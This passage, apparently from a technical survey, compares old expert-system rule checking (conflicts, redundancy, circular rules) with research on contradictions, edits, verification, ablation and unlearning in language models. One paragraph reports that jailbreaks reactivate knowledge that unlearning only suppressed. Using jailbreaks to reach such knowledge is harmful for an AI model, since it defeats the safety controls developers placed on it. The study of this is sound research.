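In the worst case, a label must distinguish every combination of present, absent and irrelevant inputs. There are 3ⁿ such environments for n inputs, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. But this happens only if the rules make all those distinctions, and Preece and colleagues estimate that a knowledge base with 25 inputs would need several million rules to do so, far more than any hand-written system had.

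KB-Reducer generated 35,000 environments and took 10 hours on a workstation of the time to check a real knowledge base of 570 rules. Boeing later ran an extended version on seven of its systems and found faults in them. None of the systems came close to the worst case, though Preece reports that the tool still needed a great deal of computation. Its developers thought checking a knowledge base in stages would make it more practical.

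COVER, the tool from Concordia University, let users choose which final conclusions to check and worked backwards from them. The number of environments grows roughly as sᶜ, where s is the number of rules for each conclusion and c is the length of the chains. With five rules per conclusion, a chain of two steps gives about 25 environments and a chain of four gives about 625. COVER then had to compare the environments with one another, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of environments.

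Although the method requires a lot of computation, Ginsberg showed that it can in principle detect every potential contradiction in a knowledge base whose rules are no more expressive than propositional logic, the logic of whole statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". If the program finishes and reports nothing, the rules contain no conflict under the constraints it was given.

### Declaring what cannot be true together

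Lockheed's EVA took its constraints as explicit declarations. Without any, it could detect only that the rules allowed both MALE(x) and not MALE(x). A user who wanted more could write

INCOMPATIBLE(MALE(x), PREGNANT(x))

and EVA's theorem prover would then try to prove that someone was both. Working backwards through the rules, it assumed every input it reached and kept a list of those assumptions. If the proof succeeded, the list told the user which inputs would produce the conflict. EVA ran a separate search for each declaration, whereas KB-Reducer found all the conflicts in one pass. Lockheed's papers demonstrated EVA only on very small examples, so it is unclear how well the search would have coped with a large knowledge base.

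A declaration of this kind is about the world and does not refer to any particular rule, so people can apply it to statements from any source, including a language model's answers. Labels are harder to apply elsewhere because a program has to trace them through rules.

### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) applied constraints to the answers of Macaw, a question-answering model. They collected 2,612 constraints, mostly about animals and plants, from two public databases. Some were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and others were exclusions, such as "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish". They then asked Macaw yes/no questions about 85 kinds of animal and plant and stored each answer, which they called a belief, with the model's confidence in it.

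Consistency was the share of constraints that the answers respected, counting only constraints whose condition the answers met. It was about 72 percent for Macaw's own answers. The model answered yes to almost every true statement, but nearly half of its yes answers were wrong, including one that a poodle is a bathroom.

The researchers repaired the answers with a solver, a program that chooses true or false for every statement. Overruling an answer carries a penalty that depends on the model's confidence, breaking a constraint carries another, and the solver looks for the lowest total. In Macaw's answers, for example, a pine was both a plant and a vertebrate. Dropping "plant" would have contradicted other answers, such as "a pine is a tree", so the solver dropped "vertebrate". Consistency rose to about 95 percent. Accuracy, scored to reflect both false yes answers and missed true ones, rose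 from 69 to 86 out of 100.

The solver could also make a right answer wrong. Macaw had correctly rejected "a rat is a cat". But rats have tails and catch mice, and the constraints included weak rules that inferred the animal from such features. Together these outweighed a strong constraint, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true, which improved consistency but introduced an error. With KB-Reducer, a person would have seen the conflict and decided what to change.

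In the BeliefBank paper, Kassner and colleagues cite Johan de Kleer's 1986 system for tracking which assumptions support which conclusions, which is also the source of KB-Reducer's labels. BeliefBank repairs only the stored list of answers and does not change the network.

Collecting constraints by hand is slow, so *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) uses a second language model to estimate them by judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The method, ConCoRD, scores each possible set of answers by multiplying together the odds, p/(1 − p), of each statement accepted as true and a factor of 1 − q for each broken constraint. Here p is the first model's confidence in the statement, and q is the second model's confidence in the constraint. ConCoRD keeps the set with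 the highest score.

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.95 to "Pip is a penguin" and 0.80 to "Pip can fly", and a constraint says that penguins cannot fly. The odds are 19 and 4. Their logarithms, 2.94 and 1.39, are easier to work with because they can be added. A broken constraint adds the logarithm of 1 − q, which is negative. Leaving out a setting that adjusts how much the answers count against the constraints, the scores are:

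| Pip is a penguin | Pip can fly | Certain constraint | Constraint at 0.9 | Constraint at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | forbidden | 2.03 | 3.13 |
| true | false | 2.94 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| false | true | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the constraint is certain, the best choice is to keep "is a penguin" and change "can fly" to false. The same happens at 0.9, or any other value above the threshold, which is 0.75 in this case. At 0.7, the penalty is too small, so ConCoRD leaves the contradiction in place. The method also relies on the more confident answer being right. If the two confidences were swapped, it would keep "can fly" and change "is a penguin" to false, even though Pip is a penguin.

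On the BeliefBank questions, ConCoRD raised the accuracy score of one version of Macaw from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. With the hand-collected constraints instead of the estimated ones, consistency was slightly higher, at 0.934, but accuracy was lower, at 0.862. The estimated constraints seem to have been good enough for this purpose, at least for simple facts about animals and plants.

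### How often newer models contradict themselves

Macaw is old and small, but later models have also given contradictory answers. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models to order things two at a time, for example by date. If a model's answers put A before B, B before C, and C before A, the three answers together are contradictory, even though any two of them are consistent. This resembles a conflict along a chain of rules, and the constraint here is that an event cannot come before itself.

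Lin and colleagues measured inconsistency as the smallest share of answers that must be reversed to get a possible order. On one set of 20 ancient items, it was 9.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 13.7 percent for GPT-4o and 14.7 percent for o4-mini. On recent items, all three were below 4 percent. Some smaller models exceeded 80 percent on at least one task. These figures are upper limits because the researchers used an approximation, since finding the smallest set of answers to reverse is intractable in general.

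Negation is another source of contradictions. If a model names Paris as a city in France and then names Paris again when asked for a city that is not in France, the two answers conflict whatever the facts are. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that when a question was negated, models changed their answer only 28.9 to 62.6 percent of the time. When they did, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city.

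*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) uses 350 basic questions and four variations on each, made with double negatives and other logical changes. In tests run in April 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 98.9 percent of the basic questions correctly but got all five versions right in only 86.6 percent of cases. OpenAI's o4-mini, which always reasons before it answers, did so in 96.9 percent.

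One wrong answer or one "cannot be determined" was enough to fail all five versions, so these scores do not directly count contradictions. Setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer left its total at 86.6 percent, because it improved from 50 to 94 percent on questions with several negatives but gave 119 mistaken "cannot be determined" answers to questions about "all" and "some". Without the "all" and "some" questions, it scored 97.7 percent.

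The improvement on negated statements suggests that many of the failures came from misreading the question. If GPT-5.4 had stored contradictory facts about cats, extra time to work through "it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals" would not have helped so much. A conflict in an expert system, by contrast, is in the rules, so it will recur however someone phrases the case.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, applied declared constraints to the probabilities a model gives to the next word instead of asking it for answers. They tested models with up to 14 billion weights that had not been trained to act as assistants. One constraint required exactly one completion in a pair to be acceptable, as with "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany". The largest Gemma model did better than chance on 23.8 percent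 of these examples and the largest Qwen model on 12.6 percent.

A model can fail without contradicting itself, so this result may be less serious than it looks. If the model treats each completion as acceptable with probability 0.1, the chance that exactly one is acceptable is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, well below the 0.5 that counts as chance. Such a model mostly rejects both completions rather than placing Paris in two countries. A constraint in KB-Reducer or EVA forbids only the case in which both statements hold, and a separate check covers missing answers.

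### Edits that contradict each other

Contradictions can also arise when people edit a model. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made pairs of edits linked by a simple rule. In one example, the first edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and the second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice. The second edit should also have removed the outdated fact that Marie's husband is Jacques.

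The researchers measured how far the probability of the outdated fact fell after the later edit. For comparison, they also edited the same fact twice in the same direction, such as by giving Marie one new husband and then another. The table shows the results for GPT-J, which has six billion weights. ROME is the method of Meng and colleagues, MEMIT extends it to several layers, and MEND trains a helper network to predict the change in weights.

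| Method | Fall in the outdated fact's probability, same fact edited twice | Fall in the outdated fact's probability, reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 99.9% | 97.2% |
| MEND | 82.4% | 60.7% |
| ROME | 94.3% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 88.9% | −1.2% |

ROME and MEMIT overwrote a fact well when the later edit began with the same person's name, but left the outdated fact untouched when it began with the other person's name. The model then held two incompatible facts about one marriage. Li and colleagues explain that both methods attach an edit to the subject of the sentence, so an edit about Jacques does not affect sentences that start with Marie. The other methods also did poorly on the less direct of the two tests that compared the new fact with the outdated one. No method made the new fact more probable than the outdated one in more than about 15 percent of cases on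 either model.

Another experiment linked two edits through a third fact. The researchers changed the language of *Hamlet* from English to French, and then changed the language Shakespeare wrote in from French to German. Since *Hamlet* is a notable work of Shakespeare's, they expected the model to say that it was written in German. The rule behind this is doubtful, because an author can write in two languages, and a careful designer would not declare it as a constraint. A more worrying result is that the edits damaged the fact that connected them. The probability that Shakespeare's notable work is *Hamlet* fell by between 25 and 90 percent, depending on the method and the model, though nobody had meant to change it. (The later section on changes to stored knowledge deals with consequences that an edit fails to reach.)

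Li and colleagues suggested using logical rules to detect such clashes before an edit. *OneEdit* (2024) describes a system that does this by comparing each proposed edit with a separate list of facts stored as triples. An edit conflicts with the list if it gives a different object for the same subject and relation, or if it clashes with a reversed relation, as in the example of Marie and Jacques. The system resolves the conflict before it changes the weights.

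This puts something close to a 1980s rule checker in front of the network. It should catch contradictions between two edits if both are on the list. But the list doesn't cover everything the model learned in training, so an edit can pass the check and still contradict something in the weights.

### Whether anyone can show that there are no conflicts

Questioning a model can reveal a contradiction but cannot show that none exists. When KB-Reducer finishes without reporting a contradiction, it has checked every permitted environment. If a thousand randomly drawn pairs of questions produce no contradiction, an auditor can only be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.3 percent of pairs drawn in the same way would produce one. The auditor would still know little about other kinds of questions, or about the same questions asked after a long conversation.

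*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a model's knowledge as a set of logical statements, much like the knowledge base of an expert system. The aim is to determine whether a response follows from the prompt together with those statements. Since nobody can read the statements, the method is to ask the model the same question in different contexts and estimate this from the consistency of its answers. This could help separate firm answers from accidental ones, but the estimate is based only on a sample.

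Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove that every input in a range chosen by the user gives an output with a property the user specifies. The program either proves this or finds an input that violates it. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe typical tasks. One is to prove that an image classifier will give the same answer if every pixel changes by at most 1/255. Another is to prove that a network's prediction of how long an aircraft part will last stays within certain limits when the sensor readings are within certain ranges, which is quite similar to a constraint on a knowledge base.

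Many of the tools work by calculating limits on the numbers in each layer. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0 and 1, copies it into two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. The simplest method calculates limits for each neuron separately, ignoring that the two are equal, so it can only show that the output is between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range into ten equal parts and treating each separately narrows the limits to −0.1 and 0.1. Better methods keep track of how the neurons are related and need fewer parts. But the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, much as KB-Reducer's environments can.

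The largest network in the 2025 competition was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and some of its tasks changed only a single pixel. Llama 3.1 8B has nearly 60 times as many weights. The gap is much wider when Llama is compared with the other transformers tested. The benchmark for transformers that classify images used two models with two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and Llama is about 100,000 times larger. The benchmark's designers made these models small because transformers are hard to verify. The only benchmark on classifying sentences used a network with about 4,000 weights. One tool could handle larger networks by a different method, but its guarantees were then only probabilistic. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round, which again compared tools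 by their speed and the size of network they could handle.

Verifying larger networks would not remove the whole difficulty, because someone also has to describe the range of inputs. It is easy to write "every pixel within 1/255 of this image" as numbers, but two sentences with the same meaning can be quite different inputs to a network, which makes "every way of asking where the Space Needle is" hard to specify. Comparing two answers is less of an obstacle, since some tasks in the 2025 competition already required a network to give a larger output for the larger of two inputs.

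*BEAVER* (2025) proves bounds on the probability that a model's response satisfies a constraint, for one prompt at a time rather than a range of inputs. It builds a tree of possible responses, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and checks each finished response against the constraint. Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.70 satisfy the constraint, responses with a total of 0.10 break it, and the rest are unfinished. The probability that the model satisfies the constraint must then be between 0.70 and 0.90, and extending the tree can only narrow this range.

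Such limits could support a proof about how likely two answers are to conflict. If a model outputs Seattle as the Space Needle's city with a probability of at least 0.97, and the United States as its country with a probability of at least 0.98, then both answers are right with a probability of at least 0.95. Someone could do the same for every question on a list and every constraint that connects them. The proof would cover only the exact wording of those questions, so a reworded question would need a new proof.

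## Redundant rules and knowledge stored more than once

A conflict can change the answer an expert system gives, but redundancy cannot. With K and E as before, a rule r in a knowledge base K is redundant if

for every permitted E, K(E) and (K without r)(E) contain the same final conclusions

Removing a redundant rule does not change the system's answers, so running test cases will not reveal it. A checker has to examine the rules themselves. Preece and colleagues describe several special cases, and the examples below are based on theirs.

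| Kind of redundancy | Redundant rule | What makes it redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | Tenured and Professor → Faculty | Professor and Tenured → Faculty |
| Subsumed rule | Professor and Tenured → Faculty | Professor → Faculty |
| Rule implied by a chain | Professor → Graduate | Professor → HasPhD, and HasPhD → Graduate |
| Rule that can never run | Undergraduate and GraduateStudent → Student | A constraint that nobody is both an undergraduate and a graduate student |
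| Rule with an unused conclusion | Professor → HasOffice | No rule has HasOffice as a condition, and it is not a declared final conclusion |

One rule subsumes another if they have the same conclusion and the first rule's conditions are all among the second's. A rule about all professors also subsumes the same rule about one named professor. A checker can find duplicate and subsumed rules by comparing two rules at a time, which takes 162,165 comparisons for a knowledge base of 570 rules. Finding a rule made redundant by a chain of other rules takes more work, because the checker has to compute what the other rules imply together.

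### Testing a rule by removing it

Lockheed's EVA used its theorem prover to find redundant rules. It removed a rule, assumed the rule's conditions were true, and tried to prove the conclusion from the remaining rules. To test "Professor → Graduate", it would invent a person known only to be a professor. The remaining rules imply that this person has a PhD and is therefore a graduate, so the removed rule is redundant. The proof uses no other facts about the person, so it holds for every professor, whatever the other inputs are.

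The test does not catch a rule whose conclusion is never used. If only one rule concludes that a professor has an office, the other rules cannot prove it, so the test does not flag that rule, even though removing it would change no final conclusion. EVA had a separate check for such rules. EVA could also miss redundancy if two rules used different words for the same thing, unless someone had declared the words to be synonyms.

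KB-Reducer used its labels instead, and counted a rule as needed if it was the only source of some environment in a label. (The results of the tool's original redundancy check wrongly depended on the order in which it built the labels.) Suppose that Professor is the only input in the chain example. "HasPhD → Graduate" and "Professor → Graduate" then both give Graduate the environment {Professor}, so KB-Reducer reports both as redundant. Either rule can be removed, but removing both would make it impossible to conclude that anyone is a graduate. EVA would report only "Professor → Graduate", because the rules do not imply that someone with a PhD is a professor.

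COVER's users had to keep in mind that a rule it reported as redundant for the final conclusions they had selected might still be needed for a different conclusion.

### Half-finished changes

Some redundancy is deliberate. The shortcut "Professor → Graduate" saves the engine a step, and a designer may put a specific rule before a general one so that the general one acts as a default, as in DMS1. In systems that add up evidence, a duplicate rule counts twice. In other systems, redundancy causes no trouble until someone revises the rules. Suppose the university begins to appoint professors without degrees. Someone deletes "Professor → HasPhD" and adds "Professor and NoDegree → not Graduate", but overlooks "Professor → Graduate". That rule still makes every professor a graduate, so it conflicts with the new rule for professors without degrees.

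Preece and Shinghal found the beginnings of this in DISPLAN, a care-planning system built for the UK health service. In plain English, three of its rules were:

- If the patient's mental state is lucid, there is no problem with mental state.
- If the patient's mental state is lucid, the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
- If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, there is no problem with that category.

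COVER reported the rule that concludes "no problem" directly from "lucid" as redundant, because the other two rules together lead to the same conclusion. Someone had introduced the idea of irrelevant assessments without fully revising the older rules. DISPLAN was already in use, and its developers' tests had not caught the redundancy, presumably because it did not change the answers. But if staff later decided that lucid patients needed an assessment and deleted the rule that made it irrelevant, the older rule would still conclude "no problem".

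An edit to a neural network could be incomplete in the same way. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg found that a network can often recall the same fact through different sets of layers, which suggests that after a change to one set, the network may still recall the original fact through another.

### Backup components

Researchers use ablation because they cannot delete a single rule from a neural network. They replace one component's output with an uninformative value while the network runs, and measure how much the answer changes.

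The best-known redundancy found this way is in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Each head separately brings in information from earlier tokens. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the network continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They measured how far the network's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John" before it converted scores into probabilities. Three heads, which they named name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the margin fell by only 5 percent, because other heads began to do the same job. They identified the eight most influential of these heads and called them backups. Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation.

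The backup heads looked more like ONCOCIN's default rules, which run only if the normal rules have failed, than like duplicate rules, which would run alongside the originals.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw similar behaviour in a seven-billion-weight model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output from other prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70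 percent of the loss.

A feed-forward block that merely stops opposing an answer is not much like a spare copy. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backups in general work this way. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal from these neurons in steps and measured how much 81 other components contributed to the right verdict. For 68 of them, the contribution followed roughly a straight line:

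contribution = own part + γλ

Here λ is the strength of the core neurons' signal. It is 1 when the network runs normally, 0 when the signal no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and −1 when it indicates the wrong verdict. The slope γ is fixed for each component. Suppose a component's own part is 0.5 and its γ is −1. Normally it contributes −0.5, which counts against the right answer. If researchers remove the core signal, it contributes +0.5 and appears to be acting as a backup, although its formula has not changed.

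Ahmad and colleagues call components with a negative γ "counterweights", and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. They also tested ten heads in the Mary and John circuit, of which seven followed the formula, all of them counterweights. If this account is right, the comparison with duplicate and default rules is weak, since a counterweight may normally oppose the conclusion that a redundant rule would support. But most of the evidence comes from a single true/false task, and the researchers chose components with visible links to words such as "true" and "false".

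Later layers in a network also seem to cancel part of the output of earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of neighbouring layers and found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The cosine between the two outputs averaged about −0.2, so if they are the same size, the later one cancels about a fifth of the earlier one. The correction grows or shrinks with the output it corrects, so ablating a layer also removes some of the correction, which makes the layer look less important than it is. This pattern cannot explain the backup heads found in GPT-2, because GPT-2 did not show it.

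Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads, one after another, from Pythia-410M, a small open model. The backup response grew, while the opposition from heads that suppress copying fell almost to zero by the tenth removal, so further losses would have to be made up in some other way. Cutting only the direct connections to selected backup heads did not produce the same response, which suggests that the effect of removing a retrieval head also reaches them by other routes.

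### Knowledge left behind by unlearning

Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer gives out certain information, such as private or harmful material. Developers usually test it by questioning the model. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also examined the weights and found that existing methods mostly suppressed the knowledge without erasing it.

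An earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), describes how they did this. They used the values that the feed-forward blocks add to their output. Multiplying a value by the weights that produce the network's final scores shows which tokens it makes more likely. For one value in Llama 2 7B, those tokens included "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry" and "wand". The model has 352,256 such values, so the researchers used a simple score to discard 30 percent, had GPT-4 rate the rest, and reviewed the best candidates by hand.

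They then added random noise to each remaining value and kept the value only if answers about its concept changed a lot while answers about other concepts stayed similar. About a fifth of the candidates in Llama 2 and a quarter of those in a second model, OLMo 7B, failed this test. That left 285 values, which the researchers called concept vectors.

Unlearning barely changed these vectors. A model that had stopped answering questions about Harry Potter could still have its Harry Potter vector. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's training, made such vectors more active again. Damaging the vectors themselves removed the knowledge and made jailbreaks less successful.

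This is like blocking a conclusion in an expert system by adding a new rule without removing the old one. DISPLAN's half-finished change also left something behind, but that leftover was harmless, whereas here anyone who gets past the block can use the knowledge that remains. The researchers chose concepts that had a clear vector, so the result does not show how much survives when knowledge is spread more widely. A trace that nobody can find would be harder to remove and to check for.

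Unlearning can also leave a different trace, in the model's outputs. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can detect from these outputs whether a model has undergone unlearning, even when the prompts are unrelated to the removed information. An auditor could use this to find out that someone has changed the model, but not whether the old knowledge is still there.

### Dead neurons and absorbed features

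A dead neuron, one that stays inactive on every text researchers have tried, resembles a rule that can never run, but the evidence that it will never activate is weaker. COVER could prove from a declared constraint that the faulty rule in NASA's system would never run, whereas a neuron that has been inactive on a million texts may respond to the next one. To prove the neuron dead, researchers would have to show that no activation the layer can receive matches its key. This is a task for formal verification, which has the difficulties of scale described earlier.

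The comparison also depends on the network's design. In some networks, the function f turns every negative match into exactly zero, so a neuron can be completely inactive. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models that Ahmad and colleagues studied use smoother functions. Llama's turns a match of −3 into about −0.14, so a neuron may be almost inactive but never fully off. In any case, a rule that can never run often points to its author's mistake, as NASA's did, but nobody writes a neuron by hand. An auditor who finds a dead one therefore learns little except that the network may not need it.

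Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few meaningful items, produce something more like a specific rule pre-empting a general one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an item in one autoencoder that appeared to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a more specific item for that word was active instead.

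The specific item, for the word "short", had absorbed part of the general "starts with S" item. It was only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the general item, but it was about five times as active on "short", so it contributed a similar amount to that direction. When the researchers removed this part from the "short" item, ablating the item no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

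Training encourages absorption because it penalises an autoencoder for using more items. Every time "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so one item that covers both costs less than two. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four artificial features. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder learned one item for each. They then changed feature 1 so that it occurred only together with feature 0, and the autoencoder learned these two items in place of the original pair:

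- An item that is active if feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent, and represents feature 0.
- An item that is active if feature 1 is present, and represents both.

Absorption appeared in every language-model autoencoder tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. Changing the number of items or the strength of the penalty did not remove it.

The autoencoder has in effect added the kind of condition that the general rule in DMS1 lacked, so its general item means "starts with S, but is not 'short'". A person looking at examples will probably label the item "starts with S" and miss the exception. If the label were "intends to deceive", the cases the item leaves out could matter a great deal. The exception is part of the autoencoder, a tool for reading the network, and may not exist in the network itself. A checker working on the labelled items could therefore report a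 gap or an overlap that the model does not have.

### What ablation can and cannot show

EVA's test and ablation both remove something and look for a change, but EVA's proof covered every permitted input, while an ablation covers only the texts that researchers run. Wang and colleagues, for example, used sentences built from 15 templates. They thought training was unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, and that parts were more likely to look redundant because researchers study only one narrow task. A head that seems unnecessary for choosing between Mary and John may be essential for another task, just as a rule that COVER reported as redundant for one set of conclusions could be needed for another set.

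Removing a rule is also unambiguous, whereas removing a network component requires researchers to choose a replacement for its output. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to 2, halfway between them, removes the information about which is which. Setting it to 0 pushes it past the value for "false", so the neuron gives an exaggerated signal for the wrong answer, even though 0 may seem the more natural way to switch it off. In Ahmad and colleagues' formula, this corresponds to λ = −2. The choice of replacement could change how important the neuron looks.

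Ablating components one at a time can make a needed component look useless. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues could remove any single feed-forward block after the first layer and the network still did well on the Mary and John task. When they removed all of those blocks together, it could no longer do the task. KB-Reducer's users faced the same problem when they could delete either of two rules, but not both. They could avoid it by deleting one redundant rule and running the check again, since each deletion would leave the system's answers exactly the same. A network, however, usually gets slightly worse with each ablation, so losses that look harmless can add up.

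Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only in the intact network. Its activation, its influence on the output and the effect of ablating it can all be identical. Their remedy is to remove the main components first and then test the others:

score = effect of ablating the component after the main ones are gone − its effect while they are in place

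Suppose component A of a network produces the right answer, component B produces it if A fails, and component C does nothing. Ablating B or C alone has no effect. Once A is ablated, ablating B makes the network lose the right answer, while ablating C still changes nothing, so B gets a high score and C gets zero.

On the Mary and John task, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time. The best method that used only the intact network reached 67 percent, with chance at 50 percent. The 94 percent figure fell to about 40 percent when the researchers first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage. For other tasks, the scores correlated only weakly (0.12 on average) with a direct measure of which heads made up for the loss.

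To use the method, researchers must also know which components are the main ones. Otherwise they would have to try every combination, and even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tested a sample of these subsets by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole network, then comparing how the two performed. The results differed little when they removed random subsets or whole groups of similar heads. But a search that picked heads one by one to maximize the difference found subsets that produced a difference of up to 87 percent of the network's original margin, so the circuit still lacked something the network could use.

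## Circular rules and beliefs that support each other

A redundant rule leaves an expert system's answers unchanged, but a circular chain of rules can stop it from reaching an answer at all. Let r be a rule that concludes H. Preece and Shinghal define a circularity as a case in which, for some environment E,

r cannot run on E, but r can run on E together with H

The rule that should establish H therefore requires H first. If the user cannot supply H and no other rule leads to it, the system can never conclude H from E.

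### Searching for a cycle

CHECK, the Lockheed program that Nguyen and colleagues described, finds circular chains by recording which rule's conclusion is a condition of which other rule. Suppose a university has these four rules:

| Rule | Its conclusion is a condition of |
|---|---|
| 1. UniversityMember and Enrolled → Student | Rules 2 and 4 |
| 2. Student → HasStudentCard | Rule 3 |
| 3. HasStudentCard → Enrolled | Rule 1 |
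| 4. Student and HasBScDegree → GraduateStudent | none |

One simple way to search the table for loops is to cross out any rule that leads to no other remaining rule, and repeat until there are no more to cross out. This removes rule 4 immediately. Rules 1, 2 and 3 remain because each leads to another remaining rule, forming a loop from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1.

The formal definition gives the same result. If we know only that someone is a university member, rule 1 cannot run. If we add that the person is a student, rule 2 implies that they have a card, rule 3 implies that they are enrolled, and rule 1 can then run, which implies that they are a student.

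Later tools found cycles while doing other work. According to Preece and colleagues, EVA listed the rules on every path to a conclusion and looked for a rule that occurred twice. KB-Reducer could not sort the rules in a loop into levels, because a rule would have to be above itself. It could report the loop but could not go on to check for conflicts or redundancy. COVER could continue with these checks, and on the five systems that Preece and Shinghal studied, searching for cycles added little time to its quickest checks.

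A cycle in the table is not always a circular argument. For example, the rule "if x is a parent of y, and y is an ancestor of z, then x is an ancestor of z" has a conclusion that matches one of its own conditions, but each use of the rule moves down one generation, so the chain ends. Preece and colleagues' definition excludes such cases because it requires the rules to link up when the same names replace the variables throughout. Here, x and y would have to be the same person, who would then be their own parent.

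### The loop in DISPLAN

The care-planning system DISPLAN contained a loop that is hard to see by reading the rules one at a time. In plain English, the rules were:

- If the additional services include a service for some problem, then the patient's supporting services include it.
- If the patient needs extra support with mobility, then the additional services include an occupational therapist for mobility.
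- If the patient's carer cannot help with a problem, and the supporting services do not include any service for it, then the patient needs extra support with that problem.

Suppose DISPLAN has to determine whether an occupational therapist is among the services supporting a patient's mobility. The first rule has it check the additional services, and the second has it check whether the patient needs extra support. To apply the third rule, DISPLAN has to establish that no service supports the patient's mobility, which it does by trying to prove that each possible service does and failing every time. The occupational therapist is one of those services, so DISPLAN returns to the original question.

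This loop is worse than the one about student cards because the third rule contains a "not". Suppose the carer cannot help and no other service is in place. If the therapist is not supporting the patient, the patient needs extra support, so the rules add the therapist. If the therapist is supporting the patient, the third rule no longer applies and nothing justifies adding the therapist. If every added service must be justified by a rule whose conditions hold, there is no consistent answer for this patient. Whoever wrote the third rule presumably meant services that were already in place before DISPLAN added any, and giving those services a separate name would break the loop.

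### When a loop does no harm

Some loops are definitions that work in both directions. Preece and colleagues give the example of two rules, that anyone with a degree is a graduate and that any graduate has a degree. If the user can supply either fact, the system can infer the other. If the user can supply neither, and no other rule leads to them, both rules are useless. If the user can supply only the degree, the second rule adds nothing.

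The effect of a circular rule also depends on the engine. Many engines detect a loop before entering it and stop, so a two-way definition causes no trouble. But stopping does not supply a missing answer. If an engine abandons the DISPLAN loop and treats the therapist as absent, its answer depends on where it happened to stop.

Preece and Shinghal found that designers had sometimes included loops deliberately to model repeated reasoning steps. They listed circularity among the three types of anomaly least likely to indicate an error. A reported cycle is therefore mainly a reason to ask which of its facts the user can supply.

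### Well-founded support

A loop can also keep a conclusion in place after the evidence for it is gone. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle and others developed in the 1970s and 1980s, deal with this problem. They work alongside a reasoning program and record a justification for each conclusion, so they can withdraw the conclusion if its justification no longer holds.

Suppose a university believes that Sam has a degree because he showed a certificate. It infers that he is a graduate, and under the two-way definition, being a graduate then becomes a second justification for believing he has a degree. If the certificate turns out to be forged, a badly written program might remove the first justification but keep both beliefs because the second remains, even though the beliefs are now supported only by each other.

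The correct method is to first withdraw everything that depended on the certificate, including the belief that Sam is a graduate. The program then looks for other justifications and, in this case, finds none.

Doyle's system required every belief to have well-founded support, which Doyle (1983) defined precisely in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*. The argument for a belief must fit in a finite list in which each statement is either a premise or follows from earlier statements. With the certificate gone, neither "Sam has a degree" nor "Sam is a graduate" can come first in such a list. If a justification applies only in the absence of another belief, that belief must be absent.

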